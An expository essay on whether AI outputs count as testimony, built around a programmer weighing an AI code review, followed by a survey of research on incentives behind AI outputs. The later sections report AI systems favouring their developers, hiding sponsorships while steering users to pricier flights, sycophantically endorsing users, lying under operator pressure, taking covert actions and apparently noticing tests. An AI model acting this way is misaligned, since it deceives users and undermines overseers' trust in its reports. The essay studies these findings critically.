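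Using ranges has an odd consequence, however. Before the report, she had a definite probability of 0.70 that the code was safe. A report of "safe" replaces it with a range from 0.70 to 0.98, and if she also allows for alarmist reviewers, a report of a flaw replaces it with a range from 0.11 to 0.70. She therefore knows in advance that either report will leave her less definite, an effect statisticians call dilation. It is less worrying here than it sounds, since she at least learns from either report which side of 0.70 the probability supported by her evidence lies on.

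A second oddity is that she can learn about the reviewer's honesty only if she excludes the extreme probabilities, which takes some of the knowledge she said she lacked. If her range for honesty runs from 0 to 1, ten correct reports leave it unchanged, because evidence can't move a probability of 0 or 1. If it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the only alternative to an honest reviewer is one that always says "safe", ten correct reports out of ten narrow it to between 0.70 and 0.995. Excluding the extremes still takes less knowledge than settling on an exact probability, since it is easier to have grounds for thinking that at least one reviewer in ten is honest than for thinking that exactly half are.

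The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection in 2010. Suppose a person's range of probabilities for some claim runs from 0.1 to 0.9. She is offered a bet that wins £15 if the claim is true and loses £10 if it is false, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Each bet looks bad on some probabilities in her range, so it seems she may refuse each. But together they pay £5 for certain, and Elga thinks it irrational to turn both down. A defender of ranges can say that she should consider the bets as a pair if she knows that both are coming. This works in the example, but her range then doesn't determine her choices without some further rule, and people disagree about the rule. One candidate is to act on the worst probability in the range, which is close to the caution that Faulkner recommends to hearers facing uncertainty. If her range includes certainty that the reviewer is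 interested, she would ignore every reassuring report under this rule.

The programmer could also suspend belief about whether the code is safe, which means believing neither that it is nor that it isn't. She can do this without assigning a probability to its safety, or even while thinking it is probably safe. For example, someone who knows a die is fair can assign a probability of five-sixths to its not landing on six, and still needn't believe that it won't.

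One objection is that hearers would then have to suspend belief about nearly everything strangers tell them. But when little is at stake, rough knowledge of how often strangers mislead people is enough. Another objection is that suspending belief wastes evidence, since the report may well have come from an honest reviewer. But the programmer can still conclude that her code is at least as likely to be safe as it was before, and wait for evidence that would justify a stronger conclusion. She also doesn't need an exact figure for the reviewer's honesty. If she must be 95 per cent sure before believing the code is safe, she only needs grounds for putting the chance of honesty above 0.93, and she has none if she has no idea what that chance is.

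A more serious objection is that she still has to release the code or hold it back, and suspending belief doesn't tell her which. The costs alone can sometimes settle the question. Suppose she could instead pay a specialist who would find any flaw. If a flaw would cost less than about three times his fee, she should release the code even if the report is worthless, because a 0.70 chance of safety is good enough. If it would cost more than about forty-five times his fee, she should hire him even if she is sure the reviewer is honest, because honest reviewers make mistakes. The reviewer's motive affects her decision only between these limits, and a flaw in password handling may well cost more than the upper one.

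## Whether AI outputs are testimony

The calculations about honest and interested reviewers need only two figures, which are how often a reviewer reports "safe" when the code is safe and how often it does so when the code is flawed. The same calculations would work for a smoke alarm. Most accounts of testimony need more. Anti-reductionists hold that the programmer has a right to believe what a speaker tells her, and defenders of the assurance view hold that the speaker's guarantee gives her a reason to believe it. Neither view supports her believing an AI system unless it can tell people things.

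Testimony is usually defined as one person telling another something. Taken literally, this definition excludes present AI systems, since hardly anyone thinks they are persons. But philosophers framed it with human speakers in mind, which raises the question of whether they have a good reason to keep the restriction.

### Answering for a statement

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, offer one. They start from the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, nobody can sensibly blame the weapon, and it may be unfair to blame people who could not have predicted what it would do. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Sparrow and Flenady argue that it produces a similar gap in what people may believe:

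1. To assert something is to act, and whoever asserts it takes responsibility for its being right.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output is not, by itself, a reason for belief. It becomes one only when a person vouches for the machine, which means accepting responsibility for the quality of its outputs.

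The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to its consequences and to defending it with reasons. If she says that an object is made wholly of copper, she has to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. She also commits herself to acting accordingly. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't understand the sentence and isn't prepared to grab a favourite toy and run.

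For the second step, Sparrow and Flenady draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on how people recognise each other's feelings. People can tell remorse from irritation at being caught only because faces, voices and bodies express the difference. If someone claimed that a machine resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse, nobody would know how to find out whether it did. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this argument is controversial, but they add that readers can ignore it if they accept for other reasons the common view that machines aren't responsible, since their conclusion follows from any version of that view.

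Brandom also imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He concedes that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together, just as she could infer something about the light from a photocell's response. But she can reason only from the fact that the parrot squawked, whereas when a person says that a thing is red, she can use what he says as a premise. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawks. They accept that someone may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs accordingly, but they think the responsibility for doing so is hers.

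This concession makes the argument's conclusion much milder than its fourth step suggests. If the programmer knew that the AI system reliably cleared only sound code, she would have a good reason to believe that her code was sound, whether or not anyone vouched for the system. But she would have no one to share the responsibility with. If attackers broke in after a human reviewer had passed the code, her employer could ask him for his reasons, whereas if she had relied on the system, she would have to defend that decision herself, and "the machine said so" would at best excuse her.

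The parrot is also a poor comparison for a system that can draw consequences from its own outputs. Sparrow and Flenady reply that a chatbot may report that red things are coloured but can't stop when a light turns red. Their reply is weaker now that some systems can edit files and run programs, and so can repair a flaw they have reported. But nobody can yet demand an apology from such a system for a flaw it missed, or expect one to mean anything.

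### Who can vouch

Sparrow and Flenady think people seldom notice the gap because someone, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before anyone relies on it. The person vouching needs some way of telling whether the machine works properly, but doesn't have to explain how it works. It may be enough that they have watched it perform reliably and that their peers respect their judgement. Communities decide whose vouching counts, and they can change their minds, as judges can depart from a precedent. Sparrow and Flenady therefore think that people can hide the gap but never close it.

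In the code review case, the obvious voucher is the developer, which has an interest in the programmer believing that its system works. Vouching tells her whom to hold responsible, but she still has to decide whether to believe the developer, just as a car buyer has to decide whether to believe a dealer who guarantees his own cars. A promise to pay for any damage would be some evidence that the developer trusts its system. A licence that disclaims all liability for errors, as software licences commonly do, is closer to a refusal to vouch.

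Sparrow and Flenady also warn that people may hold someone responsible for a machine's claims even though that person never agreed to vouch for them or could not check them. This could easily happen to the programmer. If her employer requires a person to approve every change and she clicks the button, the company's records will show that a person vouched for the review, even though she understands it no better than before.

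### Reasons for restricting testimony to persons

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the view that only people testify: a testifier intends to convey something, others can assess her as a rational and responsible agent, and she is someone they can trust. The third assumption owes much to the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued that people we trust can betray us, whereas objects we rely on can only disappoint us.

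Jennifer Lackey holds that testimony comes only from persons because persons, unlike other sources of belief, have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives". Apart from this restriction, her definition of testimony seems broad enough to include AI systems. In her view, a speaker testifies that p if she reasonably intends her act of communication to convey that p, or if others can reasonably take it to convey that p. Sylvia Plath's diaries count as testimony under the second condition, although she did not write them for publication. An AI system's report that code has no security flaw seems to meet the same condition.

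This is a strange reason for excluding a source whose outputs may reflect somebody's motives. Motives matter to the theory of testimony because they can lead a speaker to misreport the facts. A tree has no motives that could distort how tall it looks. If a developer's interests or a system's training can push the system's reports toward a claim whether or not it is true, those reports resemble human testimony in the respect Lackey mentions, even if the system has no desires.

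Sanford Goldberg thinks that a testifier must be an agent whom others can fully assess for rationality and responsibility. He supports this by observing that when a computer gives people false information, they blame the programmer or the way they used the program, not the computer.

Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements of train times and recorded telephone messages "fake testimony", because they sound like a person making statements although nobody is making any. But she doesn't think a hearer loses her basis for believing such an announcement when she learns that a machine produced it. The word "fake" therefore describes the kind of source and not how far to trust it. A traveller can believe the announcement because she knows how railways work and that they have little to gain by sending passengers to the wrong platform. For a reductionist like Fricker, who already demands evidence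 about human speakers, very little changes if the source is a machine.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong by a writer who posts as TsviBT, defends a stricter position on text from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. TsviBT argues that readers care about the mind that produced a text. Someone who publicly asserts something stakes her reputation on it, and others can question her, track how often she is right, and watch her views develop. None of this is true of a language model, so anyone who publishes its text as though a person had written it makes readers "interact with nothing".

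Several commenters objected. One pointed out that models do investigate, for example when they write code, find that it fails and correct it. TsviBT answered that the essay was about the kind of investigation that produces new concepts. Another commenter compared two imaginary posts, one giving a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture (an unproved claim about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a whole number) and the other collecting first-person accounts by Vietnam War veterans. If a language model had produced both, the number would still be valuable, because anyone could check it, but the accounts would be worthless.

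The all-clear the programmer received falls between the two. It doesn't describe anyone's experience, and a specialist could check it at some expense. But she can't check it herself, so its value to her depends almost entirely on its source.

### Whether an AI system can make assertions

Some philosophers approach the question through assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. If AI systems can't assert anything, it is hard to see how they could testify. In "AI Assertion", Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those who deal with it can sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness might give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model still couldn't be sanctioned.

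Their first requirement matters even to someone who doesn't care how assertion is defined, because it separates a system trained to be correct from one trained to win approval. A report of "no flaw" from the second might have the function of satisfying the user, which it would do just as well if it were false.

Other philosophers think that AI systems can assert things, or do something close enough that the difference is unimportant. Suppose an airline employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight is boarding, and a computer makes the same announcement the next day. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have argued that the two messages have the same function and sound the same to passengers, who learn from both for the same reason. Anyone who insists that assertion requires beliefs and intentions can call the second announcement a "quasi-assertion", but the difference may be only in the name.

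Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to show that there is more than a name at stake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the central cases of assertion, a speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the hearer.
2. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the hearer. He is disposed to give her goal in the conversation proper weight when he decides what to say, and to act accordingly.
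3. Anyone who shows such respect in a joint undertaking has a claim to receive it in return, since the other party would otherwise be taking a free ride.
4. Language models have no such claim on the people who use them.
5. So language models don't have discursive respect, can't be cooperative speakers, and can't make assertions.

If this is right, Almotahari suggests, people may learn things from language models as they do from reliable clocks. People can learn the time from a clock, but the clock doesn't tell them the time in the way a friend does. Almotahari adds that some animal signals fit neither description and might be a better comparison.

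The fourth step will not persuade everyone. Someone who believes that a model does give weight to the user's goals could conclude from the third step that people owe it something, and the argument needs an independent reason to rule this out. The argument is also of limited use to hearers. A dishonest car dealer has no discursive respect for his customer, yet he makes assertions, and Almotahari explains such speech as a breakdown of the cooperation that makes conversation possible. The dealer could have cooperated and a language model couldn't, but the customer, like the programmer, still has to judge a statement without being able to count on the speaker's concern for her.

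### Concepts close to testimony

Freiman accepts that AI systems lack intentions and responsibility, but thinks that people learn from them in a way that the theory of knowledge should describe. He proposes the concept of AI-testimony, which an output must meet three conditions to satisfy:

- It states a proposition, or the audience can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated it, and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
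- The hearer experiences it much as she would experience the same testimony from a human being.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach its pads, because a person composed the sentence. It also excludes a phone that reads out a message from the user's brother, because the testimony is the brother's. A virtual assistant that looks up the latest vaccination figures and puts them into a sentence meets the condition. The third condition is a matter of degree, since talking to a humanoid robot resembles talking to a person more than exchanging text messages does. The report on the programmer's code meets all three conditions, because it states that the code has no flaw, nobody wrote it, and it reads like a colleague's review.

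Under this concept, questions about intention, responsibility and trust apply to the people and institutions behind the system. Freiman leaves open how to divide responsibility among them, which is difficult when many contributed to the result.

In his master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that a new concept like AI-testimony does little to answer the questions that matter, such as when people may rely on an AI system, and can leave out relevant cases. In his example, a student asks several language models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor sees that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The essay may not count as AI-testimony because the student selected it. Selection can also introduce bias even if the system is impartial, as it would if a colleague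 ran the security review five times and forwarded the programmer only the most reassuring result.

Petruzella (2025) notes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people assess AI outputs for truth, argue with them, treat a retraction as a correction, expect consistency and get annoyed by evasive answers. Petruzella uses a distinction that the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker) took from Edward Craig. People can treat something as a mere source of information, as they treat a thermometer, or as an informant, whom they hold to the standards of honest and careful speech. In ordinary conversation, they treat AI systems as informants.

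Petruzella's main complaint is that they stop doing so when a system makes claims about its own experiences. A critic can defend this difference by arguing that what a model has learned about history goes back to the work of historians, but human descriptions of feelings can't teach it anything about its own states. Petruzella grants that the objection has force, but replies that people believe each other's reports of feelings without any such backing. Petruzella adds that in practice people trust factual outputs because they can check them. This explains a good deal of ordinary trust in AI systems, but it gives the programmer no reason for trust, since she can't check the output that concerns her.

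Treating AI outputs as testimony doesn't make them testimony. Petruzella claims only that people who already base beliefs on AI outputs should evaluate those outputs by the same procedures as other testimony, however much credence the outputs deserve. The programmer can accept this. Under the same procedures, she would ask about a stranger's interests if he gave her an unsupported all-clear and might be working for someone with an interest in the release.

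The charge that people discount AI systems merely for being AI systems is weaker for claims about code than for claims about feelings. A source's category can be good evidence of its reliability. A diner who discounts an enthusiastic review because many such reviews are advertisements is not prejudiced against its writer.

Petruzella identifies a problem with asking a system whether anything biases its reviews. If training shapes what a system reports about its inner states, neither its claims nor its denials are reliable evidence about those states. Petruzella calls this the credibility trap, and notes that people tend to accept a system's denial that it has feelings but dismiss the opposite claim as a product of training. A system's denial that it has an incentive to reassure the user deserves the same caution, because the training that might have produced the incentive might also have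 produced the denial.

### Treating the system as if it testified

Bell suggests that philosophers stop trying to decide whether AI systems testify and instead reason about them as if they did. Scientists often use one thing as a model for studying another, and he proposes using the human testifier as a model of the AI system. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, he holds that a conclusion about the model carries over to the AI system if the two share observable features, those features account for the conclusion in the model, and no known difference between the two interferes.

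One of his examples is a layperson who has to choose between two experts. She can look at their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and signs of bias. These are evidence of whether an expert is likely to be right, and they don't depend on the expert having feelings or intentions. So the same advice applies to a choice between two AI systems.

Bell's test also shows which results about interested human sources carry over to AI systems. The calculation about honest and interested reviewers does, because it depends only on how often each kind of reviewer gives each report. The argument that a biased adviser learns to exaggerate more when his audience discounts his words carries over only to a system that adjusts to its users' reactions. Guilt and resentment, which help keep human speakers honest, don't carry over unless the system has something that works the same way.

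Bell admits that his method is better for questions about a system's role than for questions about how it works inside. He lists further training on people's feedback among the features with no human counterpart, and that training is one possible source of the system's unknown incentive in the programmer's case. Comparing the system with a human adviser can therefore show her how much an incentive would weaken the report, but not how likely the system is to have one.

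### Whether a speaker must believe what it says

A traditional reason for excluding AI systems as sources of testimony is that speakers can pass on only knowledge they have, and knowledge requires belief. Lackey's example of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution without believing it, counts against this. If her pupils gain knowledge from her lessons, then a speaker need not believe or know what she says, and an AI system's lack of beliefs doesn't disqualify it.

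A defender of the traditional view can answer that the biologists who discovered what Stella teaches did believe it, and that she merely relays their knowledge, as a printed page would. This answer would also cover an AI system that repeats a date from an encyclopedia. It doesn't cover the system's report on the programmer's change, because nobody has examined that change, and if the system is right about it, nobody knew the answer beforehand. For a closer case, suppose that Stella digs up a fossil behind the school, dates it by the textbook's method, and tells her pupils that it is a million years old without believing it herself. If they can learn its age from her, as it seems they can, then testimony can give people knowledge that nobody had before.

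Stella's convictions don't affect her lessons, so something else must, presumably her duty to teach the syllabus. Suppose she would have taught creationism just as diligently if the school board had asked her to. Her accuracy would then depend on the board's, and a parent deciding whether to rely on her lessons should ask what the board wanted and why. Similarly, whether or not an AI system believes its report, a user needs to know what determined the report's content, and whether the same influence would still have favoured a true report if the truth had been unwelcome.

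Belief also seems to matter because a speaker without beliefs can't lie. In 1973 Bernard Williams argued that a machine can't be insincere. If its output fails to match the inner state that normally produces it, the machine has merely broken down. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, use his argument against the idea that AI systems testify, and reject even the term "quasi-testimony". They compare such systems with a speedometer. A driver has no one to reproach when a speedometer fails, whereas a patient may well reproach a doctor who misses a common disease. If a machine's designers built it to produce true statements and it is working properly, its outputs will be true.

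The second condition in that sentence may not hold. If a system's training rewarded answers that users found reassuring, it could report that flawed code is safe without lying or malfunctioning, because it would be doing what its training had rewarded. It would be most like a human speaker who is indifferent to the truth, whom a hearer can't catch in a lie but would still be unwise to rely on.

### Whose testimony an output might be

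If the system itself doesn't testify, perhaps somebody else testifies through it, such as the millions of people whose writing a language model learns from. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects the idea that these writers are testifying, because they never intended to tell the user anything. He also thinks that crediting them would hide the part that engineers and companies played in shaping the output.

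According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026), a model inherits patterns from the testimony in its training text and from the ways people corrected each other's mistakes. Once training is over, however, a new fact can affect the model's outputs only through a current source, such as a search, a sensor or a test. This is a serious limit in the programmer's case. The people who wrote the training text may have explained what insecure password handling looks like, but none of them saw her code, so none of them can be telling her that it is sound.

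Freiman also considers whether an output could be the testimony of a community of experts. When laypeople believe a forecast that a hurricane will reach their city, they trust the meteorologists who use the computer model, not the model. The meteorologists look at the model's results and decide what to announce, but nobody does this for a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

The company that provides the system is a more promising candidate. A recorded platform announcement is in effect the railway's statement, because someone at the railway chose the words and means passengers to act on them. An AI developer hasn't chosen the sentence about the programmer's code and doesn't know that it exists. The company may still be liable for such a sentence. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement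 fares, and it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings give companies a reason to make their systems accurate, at least where customers will notice errors and complain. They don't show that anyone at the company knew whether a given answer was true.

TsviBT argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that a person who passes on a model's output often isn't testifying to it, and that this would hold even if language models had minds. Someone who hasn't looked into the matter doesn't know whether the text is right, and someone who has could write something better himself. The programmer should therefore be careful when a colleague sends her the system's review under his own name. Unless he has read the code, she may think she has a second person's opinion when she only has the same report again.

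The programmer's all-clear, then, is most plausibly nobody's testimony in the full sense. It is a meaningful sentence about her code that no person has asserted, although several parties may have influenced which sentence she received.

### Believing a reading

She might treat the sentence as she would an instrument reading. Goldberg calls a belief instrument-based if someone forms it by relying on an instrument's output. Freiman reviews several accounts of what justifies such beliefs. Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to defend this against objections. Alan Millar stresses the skill of recognising what a reading shows. A driver who looks at a fuel gauge knows how much petrol is left because the level in the tank moves the pointer and she has learned to read the gauge.

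Ernest Sosa argues that people may trust their senses by default, since evolution has given them a source of beliefs that they can't test independently. To rely on an instrument, however, they need a rational basis, which they get from experience. The more often its readings turn out to be right, the better their reason to accept the next one, until they take its reliability for granted. Sosa applies this to testimony as well, because he regards language as an instrument that gives people access to each other's minds.

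If the report is an instrument reading, two things change for the programmer. First, she probably loses the presumptive right to believe it. On Sosa's view, she needs a record of success before she may rely on the system, which is roughly what a reductionist would demand of any speaker. Only an anti-reductionist like Burge, who extends the presumptive right to intelligible print-outs, would let her believe it without one. Second, a reliabilist may no longer count the system's own process toward her justification. Goldberg's verdict on Fred and Wilma is that the speaker's process counts as well as the hearer's, but he doesn't extend it to clocks and other mere mechanisms. A hidden bias in the system would therefore leave the programmer's justification intact, provided she had good enough grounds for relying on the system.

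Freiman doubts that theories of this sort suit AI systems, because they assess a device's reliability and ignore the content of its sentences. He prefers a separate category, technology-based belief, for what people learn from machines that use language. The range of AI outputs seems a more important difference from simple instruments than their verbal content. A fuel gauge shows one quantity, so a driver who has tested it against the pump has tested nearly everything it does. A language model produces sentences about any subject, so a user who has seen it get history dates right has almost no evidence about whether its reviews of password handling are reliable.

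The possibility of a motive weakens the comparison with instruments more. Instruments go wrong through wear, dirt or bad design, and the usual checks are good at catching the resulting errors. Reynolds gives the example of a scale that drifts. Its owner can detect the drift by weighing things repeatedly, using standard weights, or noticing that something that relied on the measurement has failed. These checks work because the scale's error depends little on who is using it or what they hope to find.

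Someone with a stake in an instrument's reading can remove this safeguard. A sensible buyer doesn't believe the odometer in a dealer's car merely because odometers are reliable. She knows that sellers sometimes wind them back, so she compares the figure with the service records and asks who has owned the car. The odometer has no motives, and nobody thinks it is testifying, but she still worries about motives because a person who gains from her belief has had access to the device.

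Interested parties can also make an instrument or machine behave well whenever someone tests it. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced the engine's output of pollutants during them. A tester who followed Sosa's advice would have gathered a series of good results, each strengthening a false conclusion about the car's emissions on the road. Experience with an instrument justifies relying on it only if the readings we have checked are representative of those we haven't.

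Training that rewarded reassurance could distort an AI system's reports as tampering would, even if nobody intended it. Unlike a thermometer, the system also responds to what the user writes, including any sign that she is hoping for good news. If the programmer wants to treat its report as a reading, she should find out who has been in a position to change it and what they wanted it to show, as the car buyer does with the odometer.

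## Evidence on the incentives behind AI outputs

Researchers have recently measured several influences that push AI systems toward particular claims, whether or not those claims are true. A single answer seldom reveals such an influence, so most studies compare answers to requests that differ mainly in who benefits from the answer, often over thousands of trials.

### Slant toward the developer

A simple way to test whether an AI system favours its maker is to have it discuss bad news about AI companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether a story was correct. Other models, which were not told where each answer came from, scored it from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before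 running the experiment.

Finke and Casper calculated how much each company's models favoured their own maker, after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. A score of 0 means no partiality, and a score of 1 would mean that the models were as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about every other company. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no partiality in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. xAI's score, the highest, amounts to only about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale.

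One story concerned a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. When a user asked what to do about it, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, recommended no significant change and called the delay "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one". A disinterested adviser might have said the same, so no single answer would have revealed a bias toward Anthropic.

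The experiment doesn't show where the partiality comes from. A developer might want it, or it could be a side effect, for example if the training text included employees' favourable remarks about their company. A model might also have formed a goal of protecting its maker's reputation. The newest models from the four partial companies were also the least partial. Developers may be correcting the problem, newer models may be better at recognising tests, or the pattern may mean nothing. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them, for instance by showing them invented stories about Anthropic.

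Other tests of whether models favor the companies that made them give mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Each request included a post that tagged a company, and the company varied. The estimates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, which made both models.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's favouritism followed the name researchers gave it. GPT-4o rated two job candidates, one who praised GPT and one who praised Google's Gemini. When told that it was ChatGPT, it rated the admirer of GPT higher, at 5.17 against 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the admirer of Gemini slightly higher, at 5.12 against 5.05. Other versions of the experiment covered security technologies and medical chatbots, and the ratings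 favoured the assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. Operators can give a system a name they choose, so a user who knows which company built it may still not know whose products it favours.

Developers can also impose a slant directly. Finke and Casper report that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that someone had altered the standing instructions of Grok, the company's chatbot, so that it refused queries that brought up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

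### Slant toward governments

A government can influence an AI system that it neither owns nor regulates, because developers train their models on text from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence for China in *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched a public collection of training text and found that over 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing those sites would leave most of the text in place.

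They then gave Llama 2, an openly available model, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same events had a weaker effect.

To look for the same slant in a commercial product, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 political questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that had nothing to do with China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 other countries, OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language if the country had less press freedom.

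The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies can test the cause by training a commercial model without the state's text. But the Llama experiment supports a causal explanation, and Waight and colleagues have repeated some of the work on newer models. They think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional. If so, the slant benefits someone other than the developer or the operator, who may both be unaware of it.

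AI systems also cite state media. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations in 16 countries and found that, in a country's own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. The systems cited state outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic but commercial outlets at only 0.61 times theirs, so the gap need not reflect a preference for state media. One possible reason for the gap is that state outlets often have no paywall, as Waight and colleagues point out.

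### Advertising and the operator

An operator can bias a system's recommendations by asking it to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a travel assistant whose standing instructions suggested but did not require that it favour airlines paying the company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off.

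The models rarely lied about the flights, but some praised the sponsored flight disproportionately or left out prices that made it look bad, and many did not mention the sponsorship. In one test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight. The models behaved much like the salesman in Milgrom's model, who can conceal information but cannot lie, except that Milgrom's buyer knows he is dealing with a salesman.

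A human travel agent on commission might do the same, and a model that follows its operator's suggestion is doing roughly what its developer trained it to do. But a traveller normally knows that a human agent has something to sell.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment, mostly with open-source models, and got a similar central statistical estimate (0.81, against the original 0.86). It also tested ways users could protect themselves. The best of these cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, a user can ask for the options in a table and compare the prices herself. A table would help the programmer less, because she couldn't tell whether its entries about her code were right.

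Advertising in real assistants has so far been more cautious. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the companies' documentation describes clearly labelled advertisements, which in ChatGPT may appear below the answer. No publicly documented product discloses an auction for sponsored content inside the generated text. The experiments therefore show how models respond when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, but not how often operators do this.

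### Training that rewards agreement

Developers often have people compare pairs of a model's answers, then train the model toward the kind they prefer. If people prefer to hear that they are right, this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions on average 49 per cent more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or harm.

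One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only posts in which the community had blamed the poster, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. A community vote doesn't prove who was right, but it is hard to explain as independent judgement why the models sided so often with people whom nearly everyone else blamed.

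Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. People who read or received a sycophantic reply became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. In the most realistic experiment, where participants discussed a real conflict in a live chat, their sense of being right rose by about 25 per cent. Participants also rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models more and were more inclined to use them again. Developers who want satisfied customers therefore have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy.

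These studies concern personal advice. Reviewing code is more technical, and AI developers can train models for it on code with known flaws. But the programmer is also asking for an opinion of her own work, and she hopes to hear that it has no security flaw.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) suggests that if she asked the system whether anything inclines it to reassure her, its answer would be poor evidence. Šekrst studied two families of small models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Developers usually train a model first on a vast amount of general text, then on a small set of example dialogues (fine-tuning), and then toward preferred answers (preference optimisation). Šekrst counted the phrases that models use to deny having a mind. "As an AI language model" did not occur in one collection of general text and occurred about 0.3 times per billion tokens (word-sized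 pieces of text) in another, but it occurred more than 2,000 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues.

The models' answers followed the same pattern. Versions trained only on general text hardly ever described themselves as AI systems. After fine-tuning, they did so by default, and preference optimisation then suppressed claims to have an inner life. Even so, the finished model's answers depended on the wording of the question. When Šekrst asked one model whether it was conscious, it denied this 23 times out of 25. When she demanded a one-word answer, it denied being conscious 15 times and affirmed it 9 times. Under another wording, it affirmed it 19 times out of 25.

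Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the affirmations are evidence about the model's inner states, because neither depends on those states. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial systems whose makers don't publish these stages, and she did not ask them about incentives. But the finding gives some support to Petruzella's worry that the same training can create both a bias and a denial of it.

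### Lying and error

An AI system may give a false answer out of ignorance or because something favours the falsehood, and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to do so by first using neutral questions to find out what a model treats as true, then requesting the same information in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else. If the second answer contradicts the first, the benchmark counts it as a lie, even if the first answer was false. If the model gives the same false answer both times, the benchmark counts it as an error.

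*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples of six types. In one type, the operator privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user a different story. In another, the model has already produced a falsehood, and the benchmark tests whether the model will repeat it. Many leading models lied under this pressure, although most of them score well on truthfulness tests without it.

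In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a joint study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained OpenAI models, including o3, to follow written principles against such conduct. In tests not used in the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

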